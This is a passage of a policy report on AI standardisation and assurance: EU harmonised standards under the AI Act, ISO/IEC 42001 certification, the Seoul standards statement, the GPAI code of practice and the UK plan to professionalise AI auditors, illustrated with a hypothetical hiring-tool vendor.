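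BSI, which sells these certificates, makes much the same distinction. In the BSI webinar *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) said ISO/IEC 42001 assures "the organization and its AI management system". BSI sells tests of a model's fairness and robustness separately, and the presenters called these complementary to a certificate. The supermarket in the earlier example should therefore ask Brackwater which systems its certificate covers and request test results.

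The AI Act lets providers of most listed high-risk systems, including hiring tools, assess their own systems. Buyers should therefore be careful with some of the sales material. BSI wrongly told customers in one slide that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU would need a third-party assessment.

### The Seoul summit and its four commitments

On 2 December 2025, ISO, IEC and ITU jointly issued the Seoul Statement at the International AI Standards Summit. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reports about 270 participants from 49 countries, while ISO had expected more than 300 from 65. ITU lists an earlier summit in New Delhi in 2024, although techUK (2025) called the 2025 summit the first.

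The three organisations made four commitments:

- to build "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, which means considering how people and organisations use a system as well as how the technology works
- to deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community that develops and applies AI standards
- to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on training and other capacity-building

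The statement has no deadlines, budget or measures of success, so it is hard to tell whether the organisations are keeping these commitments. For example, a single seminar could count as deepening the understanding of human rights. ITU put the statement before its standardisation advisory group in January 2026. In July 2025, before Seoul, ITU had already announced that its new database of AI standards would include training from 2026. That training fits the fourth commitment but did not result from it.

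Progress on the first commitment would mean that new standards contain requirements about the setting in which people use a system. Progress on the third would mean that more experts from poorer countries and civil society attend drafting meetings, with somebody paying their costs. Progress on the fourth would mean that the organisations report how many people they have trained and whether those people went on to use or write standards.

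The second commitment is the easiest to test. Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) criticizes existing AI standards for deferring to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. A company can then meet the same standard in two countries while giving people much weaker protection in one of them. A revised standard that set a common minimum would be real progress on this commitment. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI and human rights and a method, HUDERIA, for assessing AI's effects on those rights. It offered both in Seoul as a way to connect human rights with technical standards.

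The industry group techUK welcomed the Seoul Statement because it expects converging standards to lower compliance costs for companies that sell across borders. Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* adds that large European companies are well represented in standards bodies but startups often are not. Lower compliance costs would help startups a good deal, provided established companies do not write standards that only they can easily meet.

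### A catalogue of more than 700 standards

ISO, IEC and ITU launched the AI Standards Exchange Database in July 2025. Their partners include IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards, and the UK's AI Standards Hub. According to Digital Watch's transcript of the launch, Bilel Jamoussi of ITU said there were more than 700 AI standards and technical reports. The database covers finished standards and those in development, and users can filter them by industry. When Jamoussi's team searched for AI in health, they found three standards from IEEE.

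The UN's advisory body had counted 117 AI standards a year earlier. The newer count also includes technical reports and draws on more organisations, so the two figures do not show a sixfold increase in standards.

A catalogue can prevent accidental duplication. A committee considering a standard for medical chatbots can check whether another body has already started one.

The database would do less to prevent deliberate duplication. Suppose ISO and IEEE each have a standard for testing bias in medical AI. The database would list both titles, but someone would have to read both texts closely, as they would to make a crosswalk, to find out whether one was redundant. Even then, neither organisation would have to withdraw its standard, and each would have reasons to keep its own, including sales and prestige.

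At the launch, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that the growing number of standards often confuses governments and industries. He wanted the standards bodies to meet regularly, discuss how people use their standards and reduce overlap. The database's steering committee could do this if the contributing bodies, which make up its membership, allow it. Gill also called the usual cycle for developing standards "not fit for purpose for what AI needs", but cataloguing standards does not shorten that cycle.

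### How the EU gives a standard legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has often kept technical detail out of its product laws. The law states essential requirements, and European standards explain how to meet them. For AI the procedure works like this:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular parts of the AI Act.
2. Experts draft them in a joint committee called JTC 21.
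3. National standards bodies put each draft out for public comment, known as the enquiry, and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its request.
5. If the text is satisfactory, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
6. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption that it complies with the matching parts of the Act.

The standards bodies are CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries. They set up JTC 21 in June 2021. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The four subsidised organisations can send experts to the working groups and observers to the committee, and can comment on drafts, as CEN-CENELEC (2026) explained to its committee officers.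 SBS also runs the working group for the standards on risk and quality management. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21's work, but they do not draft standards or vote.

The standards remain voluntary. Brackwater can use its own methods, but it then has to show that they satisfy the Act. If it follows a cited standard, it is presumed to comply, and an authority that doubts this has to find grounds for overturning the presumption.

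The presumption covers only what the standard covers. Some harmonised standards have an annex that matches their clauses to articles of the law. The Act requires a provider's quality management system to include a risk management system. The annex to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management, gives a presumption for this requirement only if the risk management system itself meets the Act. The standard for risk management was still unfinished in October 2026. Until it is ready, Brackwater has to find its own way to meet one of the most demanding parts of the Act.

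### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, which already sets requirements for managing AI, but ruled it unsuitable. It found "foundational differences" between the standard and the Act in their concepts of risk and the purposes of their management systems.

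ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. Suppose Brackwater's software unfairly rejects some disabled applicants, few of whom ever find out why. The company might reasonably rate this as a small risk to its business, but the harm to the applicants is serious whether or not anyone complains. The two approaches overlap because ISO/IEC 42001 also makes organisations consider effects on people, but the Act puts possible harm to people first.

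CEN and CENELEC's draft therefore defines quality as fulfilling legal requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. The usual ISO definition also includes meeting customers' expectations. Software that rejects every applicant over 50 might satisfy an employer, but it would be of poor quality under the European definition.

If Brackwater discovers that its software has broken laws on equal treatment, the Act may require it to report a serious incident to the authorities. Naderi and colleagues list this among several duties that have no equivalent in ISO/IEC 42001, including having a strategy for complying with the law and arrangements for communicating with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 does have controls for managing data, but an organisation can choose which ones to apply.

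Much of the work towards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is still useful for meeting the draft European standard. BSI's presenters rated the overlap between the two as high for leadership, planning, documents and internal review, and lowest for controls on individual products. BSI sells services for both standards, but its presenters' assessment is supported by the draft, where CEN and CENELEC match most of the general management clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and leave a blank beside the clauses on operating and monitoring AI systems.

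The EU still makes some use of international standards. Two standards, one on logging and one on evaluating language software, support JTC 21's main standards and are joint projects with ISO and IEC. They mostly cover methods, which are easy to apply across countries. A duty to report an incident to a European authority, however, is specific to EU law, and a worldwide standard can hardly include every country's version of it.

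### Missed deadlines and the standards so far

The Commission made its request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline. The Commission extended it to August 2025, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026.

Some of the delay had technical causes. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. These problems are hard to fix one standard at a time.

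That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts before the working groups made their final comments. If the enquiry on a standard had a positive result, the national bodies would skip the final vote. The new target for the standards was the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

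When the national bodies skip the final vote, JTC 21 does not address the enquiry comments until the next version of the standard. If a disability group points out a real gap during the enquiry, companies could therefore get a legal presumption of conformity from the flawed text until the revision is ready.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete the standardisation process. The enquiry on the draft ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision to cite it took effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026). The European Parliament's briefing lists it as the only one published so far.

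| Subject | Standard | Part of the AI Act | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17 | Cited, gives a presumption |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Article 9 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | Article 10 | In development |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | Articles 12–14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | Article 15 | In development |
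| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Article 15 | In development |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Supports Article 10 | In development |

EN 18286 now gives Brackwater a recognised way to organise its compliance work, but the company has no cited standard for the questions applicants would care about most, such as how accurate the software has to be and how to measure bias. The standard therefore changes less for Brackwater than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claims when it says the standard "changes everything".

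JTC 21 was not especially slow for a European standards committee. EN 18286 took about three years and five months from the Commission's request to its citation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the average European standard takes six years, and that the Commission proposed reforms in October 2026 to cut this to four. The six-year average may not be measured from the same starting point, but the original schedule of less than two years for a whole set of standards on a new subject looks unrealistic. The proposed reforms include clearer deadlines and wider use of specifications from other organisations.

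### The Digital Omnibus and the later start

The EU responded to the missing standards with Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the start date of most duties for high-risk systems.

| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

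Late standards were one reason for the change. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Omnibus also dealt with problems in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies.

Companies could have complied with the Act without the standards, and the Commission has the power to write its own substitute, called common specifications. It told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to use that power at that stage, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. The postponement was therefore a political choice. There was a good case for it, since none of the standards would have had legal effect on 2 August 2026. A large company could have hired lawyers to work out what the Act's general wording meant for its software, but a company like Brackwater would have struggled, and different authorities might have reached different answers.

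The postponement harms people whom the duties would have protected, such as job applicants in the EU, who will wait 16 months longer for them. It also weakens the next deadline, because companies that will have to follow the standards help to write them, and some now know that late standards may delay their duties. The Commission's account does not suggest that anyone delayed on purpose. But if CEN and CENELEC finish the remaining standards by the end of 2026, companies will have 11 months to prepare, and if they finish later, there will be pressure to postpone again. Having common specifications ready would reduce that pressure, because the duties could start even if the standards were late.

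### A faster route for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not requested standards for these models. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice instead.

In September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the code, and they gathered comments through plenary sessions and workshops. The code appeared in July 2025. The month before, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl prepared a complaint alleging that the consultancies helping the Commission with the code had conflicts of interest (Euronews, 2025).

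By August 2025, the code's signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories meet in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the code. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, chairs the taskforce.

The code was much quicker to produce than a standard, but it has less legal force. The Commission presents it as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing, however, only harmonised standards can give a presumption of conformity. A signatory can show the AI Office that it has followed the code, but the office does not have to presume that the signatory complied with the Act.

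Under Commitment 8 of the code, a developer must assign four roles for managing systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and risk assurance. In a typical company, a board committee might oversee a risk, the head of a product might own it, a central risk team might handle support and monitoring, and internal auditors might provide assurance. The person who owns a risk should not also be the one who assures the board that it is under control.

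The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains what this commitment means. It analyses the legal text, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries and provides a checklist. It came out in October 2026, 15 months after the code, so companies that signed in 2025 had to manage without it. JTC 21 tries to resolve such questions before it publishes a standard, which is partly why its standards take so long.

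The AI Office's relationship with developers is also becoming less voluntary. Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. The AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on enforcement that month. One of the forum's new co-chairs comes from a digital rights group, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, and the other from a Portuguese AI company, so non-signatories have at least some access to the office.

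### Who should settle questions about fundamental rights

The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights such as equal treatment and privacy. Engineers can usually agree on how much weight a ladder should hold, but the standards JTC 21 is writing on bias and accuracy raise questions that are partly political, such as how much a hiring tool's results may differ between men and women.

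Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that private organisations are writing rules with legal force while civil society is outnumbered and short of money. The group counted 143 members of JTC 21. By its count, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*.

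The Commission, however, told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey by JTC 21's own group on inclusiveness. The two counts may differ mainly because the campaigners grouped consultants with companies, while consultants might have described themselves as independent in the survey. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

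This secrecy is the strongest part of the campaigners' case. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) describes transparency as a key principle for standards bodies. Yet CEN and CENELEC restrict working documents to participating organisations, and participants promise not to reveal who else attended. Drafts can also be expensive to read. DIN (2026), the German standards body, sells the German and English draft of EN 18286 from €149.80.

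The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission argues that the ruling does not extend to drafts and minutes, because they have no legal effect, and that publishing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's business. It also opposes applying its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups, because they would exclude AI companies and their expertise. That is a good reason not to exclude companies, but it does not justify hiding their names.

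Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she called the lack of public agendas, minutes and membership lists significant, given the standards' legal status and possible effect on rights. On 25 November, the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho concluded that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

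Critics of the present system disagree about how far standards should deal with rights. The Global Network Initiative wants human rights written directly into technical specifications. The EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards should remain technical tools and not regulate workers' rights. JTC 21 would decide more about rights under the first approach and less under the second.

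Supporters of a larger role for standards can point to the range of groups that already help write them. Besides the four subsidised organisations, the children's rights group 5Rights and the network of national equality bodies, Equinet, take an active part in JTC 21. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC helped write EN 18286 from the beginning, which should strengthen safeguards for consumers. Parliament and the member states can also object to a standard after the Commission has cited it.

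The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 shows what this participation can achieve and where it falls short. One annex describes how a provider should consult the people its system might harm, starting before it designs the system and paying particular attention to disadvantaged groups. That would be a considerable improvement on common practice. But the annex is only informative, and the presumption depends on the standard's binding clauses, so under that draft Brackwater could skip the consultation and still get the presumption.

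Standards bodies could decide how to measure an effect on rights, while lawmakers and courts set the acceptable limit. For example, JTC 21 could specify how many applications Brackwater has to test and which groups it has to compare. This division is sensible but imperfect, because the choice of measure can decide the outcome, as with the hiring tool that looked fair by equal opportunity but not by selection rates.

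If standards leave such questions open, however, people may use the software before a parliament or court answers them. Brackwater assesses its own product, so its staff would choose the measure and the limit, and a court might review their choice years later. A public committee that includes consumer and equality groups is better placed to make that choice than the company alone, as long as the public can see who took part and what they decided. If the limit is disputed, the Commission could set it in common specifications and answer for it to the European Parliament.

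## The United Kingdom's attempt to organise an assurance profession

Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act and leaves AI largely to each sector's regulators. A British supermarket that wants an outside opinion on Brackwater's hiring tool can choose from many firms but has no easy way to tell which are competent. In September 2025 the government set out to make AI assurance a recognised profession, with an agreed set of skills, a code of ethics and probably a register of practitioners.

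### The problems the government identified

In its roadmap, the UK government names four barriers to a good market in third-party assurance: quality, skills, information access and innovation.

Buyers cannot easily judge quality. In September 2025, practitioners could get certificates in relevant skills, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them. The government also says, citing research by the World Privacy Forum, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use harmful measures. An earlier government report described the same 38% as tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic measures, so the share that use them could be lower.

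Assurance firms also struggle to find people who know enough about machine learning, law and governance. In a study for the government, the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to judge a system's effects on society as well as its technical compliance. Firms mostly train auditors themselves because relevant courses are expensive and often of little practical use. Newcomers have no clear way into the work.

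To give auditors better access to information, the government suggests secure environments where they can examine a system without exposing private data. The AI Security Institute has piloted one with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. The government also suggests transparency standards and official guidelines on what clients should share. To encourage innovation, it promised an £11 million fund for new ways to assess highly capable AI, with applications opening in spring 2026.

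The four barriers do not include weak demand, although the government had identified it ten months earlier. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market report from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, draws on a survey of 1,347 business leaders. Only 44% felt comfortable showing that their AI systems complied with existing British rules. Nearly all had heard of risk assessments, but only 62% knew of bias audits and 35% of red-teaming. The roadmap is mostly a plan to improve the supply of assurance, but its success also depends on more companies wanting to buy it.

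### Who counts as an assurance company

According to the government, 524 companies supplied AI assurance in Britain in 2024 and produced about £1.01 billion of gross value added (the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services they bought to produce it). The government says the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to adopting AI are removed.

Of the 524 firms DSIT counts, 84 specialise in assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the value added, a little over a third. The rest are 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and check it in-house. DSIT leaves out universities, charities and other non-profits because they do not sell commercial services.

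The total therefore gives little idea of how many firms could independently assess Brackwater's tool. Some of the developers may assess other companies' products, but others may only sell tools or check their own products. The government says third-party firms are a relatively small part of the market. In focus groups with 35 members of the public, participants did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. One said, "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff."

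The market estimates come from the consultancy Frontier Economics. Its £159,725 contract ran from November 2023 to March 2024, according to Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement site. The estimates are therefore older than the roadmap.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* gives a much lower forecast of £6.53 billion by 2035. The consultancy assumed that the market would keep growing at about the rate of the previous five years, even if many of the barriers remained. Its forecast implies growth of roughly 18% a year, while reaching £18.8 billion would take about 30% a year for 11 years. Neither that summary nor DSIT's 2024 report includes the higher figure, so readers cannot use them to check it.

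People have also attached different conditions to these forecasts. In the foreword to the 2024 report, the technology secretary wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken", but the body of the report gives that figure for a market in which many barriers persist. When the programme's expert group launched in 2026, its organisers quoted £18.8 billion. In the same announcement, techUK spoke of sixfold growth if barriers were addressed, which would bring the market close to the lower forecast.

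Even an accurate market forecast would not show whether assurance was improving, because the market would also grow quickly if every employer in Britain bought a cheap and careless audit.

### People, processes or firms

The government compared three ways to raise the quality of assurance. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope, so none of the three would establish whether Brackwater's tool treats applicants fairly, but they would help the supermarket choose someone to assess it.

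| Option | What it would vouch for | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certify or register professionals | The person who examines the tool | Clients can see who has the right skills | Needs courses, qualifications and an agreed scope for the profession |
| Certify assurance processes | The method, such as a bias audit | More consistent audits | Slow, expensive and hard to update |
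| Accredit assurance firms | The organisation that employs the assessor | A recognised mark, with access to foreign markets | Too few standards to accredit against |

The first option covers both certification and registration. Certification usually shows that someone has learned a particular subject, while registration involves assessing their skills, knowledge and experience against a professional standard. An auditor could earn a certificate in bias testing after a short course and still not qualify for a register.

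The government chose to start with individual practitioners because it thought this had the greatest near-term potential. It also had a model in the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets a professional standard for cybersecurity workers and recognises separate specialisms. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, was already calling for practitioners to be registered.

The government put off process certification partly because it can be slow and expensive. In cybersecurity, approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, and many firms decided it was too expensive. AI assessors also combine methods differently for each client. The government worried that certifying a method at this stage could suggest experts agreed on it when they did not, and that firms would then find the method hard to change.

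Accrediting assurance firms posed a similar problem. Their services vary so much that one set of requirements for all of them would be difficult to write, and there were few standards on which to base narrower sets. The government thought the most feasible approach for the time being was to accredit bodies that certify management systems.

Immature standards are also a problem for a register, because somebody has to decide what a competent assessor must know. The government accepted that it might be too early to set up a regulated industry body and professional standard. Even so, starting with people rather than processes is reasonable, because a registered auditor can adopt a better method, while a firm with a certified process might need fresh approval to use it. But two competent auditors can still use different methods and reach opposite conclusions about Brackwater, as they can under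 New York's hiring law.

UKAS accredited both BSI and PECB after the roadmap came out. PECB certifies individuals, so an accredited certificate for AI auditors was available before the government's own scheme.

Established professions may also want a share of the work. In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, said that assessors can already apply ISAE 3000 to AI, although people disagree about whether this international standard for assurance engagements is sufficient. An accountant who does so already has a professional code and a body that enforces it, but may not know how to test a model.

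### The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

In June 2026, DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, initially for one year, to lay the foundations of the profession. BCS leads it, with Emma McGuigan, a BCS fellow, as chair and BCS's chief executive, Sharron Gunn, as vice-chair. The other core members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute and two independent experts, the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the standards specialist Adam Leon Smith. The consortium also has observers and an industry advisory group, which techUK leads.

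The work has five strands, each with something to deliver in the first year:

| Workstream | First-year deliverable |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what assurance professionals need to know and do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code, and a process for registering or otherwise recognising those who follow it |
| Information access | Requirements for what assessors need to see |
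| Data standards and international interoperability | Recommendations on which data standards to adopt and how to align the skills framework with other countries |
| Building the profession | A vision paper, with recommendations on adoption, growth and future professionalisation |

The register is not yet certain. BCS calls it "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code, and the fifth strand will consider whether certification would be better. techUK says that the first year's work should provide the building blocks for a later certification scheme, and that AI auditing is the most mature part of the field.

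But auditing has different branches. The Turing Institute found that people who audit governance need more leadership and strategy skills, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge. If the register had only one category, the supermarket could hire a registered governance specialist who had never calculated a selection rate. Listing specialisms, as the Cyber Security Council does, would help prevent this.

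There is little progress to report so far. BCS's description of the Consortium, written after the launch, presents all five deliverables as future work, and the first year does not end until June 2027. In September 2026, BCS's deputy president was still making the general case for professionalising the AI industry at a technology conference in Scotland (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

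Several members have a commercial or institutional interest in the outcome. BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* says that the institute's recommendations "feature throughout the Roadmap". BCS now leads the work and would be an obvious candidate to run a register, which could bring it members and fees. BSI sells certification, and UKAS accredits certifiers. Their experience is a good reason to include them, but it would be better if someone with no stake decided who runs the register.

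### Who represents the people affected

The Ada Lovelace Institute is the only civil society organisation among the core members. It studies how AI affects society and argues for assurance that serves the public interest. Its *Going pro?* (2025) examined how training, certification, codes of conduct and membership bodies could professionalise AI assurance.

But a research institute cannot speak for job applicants the way a trade union can speak for its members. The core group includes no union, consumer organisation or disability group. The observers may include such organisations, but BCS does not name the observers in its list of founding members. Companies that build, buy and use AI have their own advisory group, while BCS mentions no equivalent for the public.

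This absence could have its greatest effect on the code of ethics. Suppose an assessor finds that Brackwater's tool marks down disabled applicants, and Brackwater decides to keep selling it. The code could require the assessor to keep the finding confidential, to resign or to tell a regulator. Brackwater would probably prefer confidentiality, and a rejected applicant would want the regulator to know. Civil society has one seat in the core group, so the applicant's view could easily get less attention than it deserves.

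### The AIQI Consortium and the AI Standards Hub

Two other groups in Britain work on closely related problems. The AI Quality Infrastructure (AIQI) Consortium began with the Walbrook AI Accord. UKAS convened it with the City of London and the TIC Council, which represents testing, inspection and certification companies. Its members include accreditation bodies, certifiers, standards organisations and research institutes from several countries.

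The AIQI Consortium deals mainly with organisations and their certificates. It promotes ISO/IEC 42001, works towards common approaches to AI testing and supports mutual recognition of certificates, so that a company would not need a new one in each country. Its chair, Adam Leon Smith, also lists skills frameworks for AI assessors among its tasks.

The AI Standards Hub, which the British government conceived and funded, helps people in Britain understand and take part in writing standards. It offers research, events and online training, including modules on assurance. In March 2025 it held a two-day summit with the OECD, the UN human rights office and Partnership on AI. According to the Hub's *Global Summit 2025*, one topic was how to build a mature assurance ecosystem.

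In principle, the three complement each other. The Hub helps experts contribute to standards, the AIQI Consortium promotes certificates based on those standards across borders, and the BCS-led Consortium decides what individual practitioners should know and how they should behave. UKAS also presents its accreditation work as aligned with the government's roadmap.

The two consortiums overlap most clearly in skills. Both are working on frameworks for people who assess AI, and both are interested in making British arrangements work abroad. The AIQI framework may be meant mainly for staff of certification bodies, while the BCS-led one covers assurance more broadly. But a bias auditor at a certification body could fall under both, and might also hold a PECB certificate. If the frameworks define competence differently, the auditor will have to prove the same skills more than once, and the supermarket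 will have to work out which credential to ask for.

Some of the same people could prevent this. Smith chairs the AIQI Consortium, belongs to the BCS-led one and is deputy chair of Britain's national AI standards committee. UKAS, BSI and NPL also appear repeatedly in this work. A simple solution would be for the two consortiums to publish one skills framework, with an extra module for certifiers. But when the same few organisations are involved everywhere, they may share a mistake that nobody outside the group notices.

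### The change of government in July 2026

Six weeks after the Consortium's launch, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and abolished DSIT, the department that had convened it. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, describes how DSIT's work was spread across government. The business department took over AI adoption. The AI Security Institute, which coordinates the Network of national testing institutes, moved to a new office around the prime minister.

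The programme's main political supporter, Kanishka Narayan, the minister who launched the Consortium, now attends Cabinet and leads a new AI Taskforce. But the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), which announced the taskforce, focuses on public services and economic growth and does not mention the assurance programme. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* that peers were pressing the government to clarify its funding and strategy for AI.

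The Consortium seems to have survived, at least as a project run by BCS, since a professional body can write a skills framework without a government department. Government support for the results is less certain. The code of ethics is supposed to be government-backed, and the £11 million fund needs a department to pay for it. The business department looks like the best fit to run the programme, because the roadmap presents assurance as a way to encourage AI adoption, but none of these announcements assigns the programme to it.

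The reorganisation may also have delayed the Consortium's work. A consultant who works with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get anything done before September or October. If the Consortium's official contacts were similarly hard to reach, it lost more than a month of its one-year term.

### What a voluntary register can change

A register can help an honest buyer who lacks expertise. A supermarket, for example, cannot test an assessor's knowledge of statistics, but it can check whether the assessor is registered. Focus groups conducted for DSIT suggest that this kind of shortcut suits the public too, since participants tended to rely on familiar brands, word of mouth and certification marks instead of studying how assurance works.

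Registration helps much less when the client wants a favourable answer. Suppose ten competent, registered assessors offer to audit Brackwater's tool. Eight would check its results for older and disabled applicants, and two would check only gender and race. Brackwater can hire one of the two, get a clean report and truthfully tell the supermarket that a registered professional wrote it.

The code of ethics could limit this by requiring assessors to state which groups they left out and why. The supermarket would then at least know what to ask about. But the code will work only if someone investigates complaints and can remove people from the register. Even then, the register is voluntary, so an assessor who is removed could keep selling audits to clients who don't check it, unlike a struck-off dentist, who has to stop practising.

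The government's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) draws on older certification schemes to argue that the standard for accrediting certifiers should be high enough to ensure competence and impartiality without keeping out new firms with better methods. The same applies to registering individuals. If the Consortium sets the standard too low, the register will lend credibility to weak assessors, and if it sets the standard too high, clients will hire unregistered ones.

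Frontier Economics found four reasons why the assurance market is smaller than it could be: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty and coordination failure. A register addresses the first by giving buyers information about sellers, and the Consortium may help with the last by getting organisations to agree. A more basic limit is that neither does much about positive externalities, which are benefits to people other than the buyer. A thorough audit of Brackwater's tool benefits thousands of applicants, but they do not pay for it, so Brackwater has too little reason to buy one.

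The consultancy identified five areas for policy: awareness, incentives to use assurance, accreditation schemes for products and professionals, research funding and consortiums. The roadmap's main actions cover parts of the last three, but none requires anyone to commission an audit.

### Skills first or legal duties first

Supporters of training assessors before requiring audits have a good practical argument. If Parliament required an audit of every hiring tool next year, thousands of employers might need assessors from a profession with no agreed training, and many would buy the cheapest report. An early law could also lock in poor methods while standards are still developing. New York City made audits compulsory but struggled to enforce the rule. Training takes years, so it makes sense to begin before any audits are required.

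The argument for legal duties rests mainly on demand. DSIT found that most buyers use assurance to protect their reputations. This gives Brackwater a reason to look for faults that could become a scandal, but much less reason to look for a bias that rejected applicants would never discover. A law would require it to look for both. A study by British regulators also offers some evidence that law creates demand. It suggests that more British customers were turning to foreign rules, including the EU's AI Act and New York's law, when they looked for assurance services.

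Law could also solve the access problem more reliably than a register. A registered assessor can ask for Brackwater's training data, but Brackwater can refuse and hire somebody else. If the law required every assessor to see that data, changing assessors would no longer help Brackwater withhold it. Proposals in the United States would go further by making auditors answer to an accreditor or supervisor.

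The two approaches are compatible, and the Consortium's skills framework would be useful under either. The weakness in the British plan is that it sets no date for deciding whether voluntary measures have worked. The 2023 lessons include a warning against waiting for scandals to force change, as they did in the sustainability sector. A review in 2028, for example, could check how many buyers require a registered assessor and whether registered assessors find more faults than unregistered ones.

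Britain could also create some demand without a new AI law. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) says its member regulators already have powers to investigate firms and hold them accountable for how their AI systems operate. The regulators could announce what kind of independent assessment they would treat as good evidence. Government departments could require a registered assessor's report whenever they buy software for hiring staff or deciding benefits. In 2024, DSIT was already planning to make a self-assessment tool for AI management part of government purchasing. Replacing self-assessment with an outside report for the riskiest purchases would give the first registered assessors some work, and the department buying the software could choose the assessor.

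## The White House Accord and the companies' outside auditors

Six large AI companies in the United States have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, although no one has yet agreed who counts as an auditor. Britain, by contrast, began by asking what an AI assessor should know. The US companies made their promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which they signed with President Trump in September. The US government had already arranged some testing of its own in June.

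### Government testing under the June order

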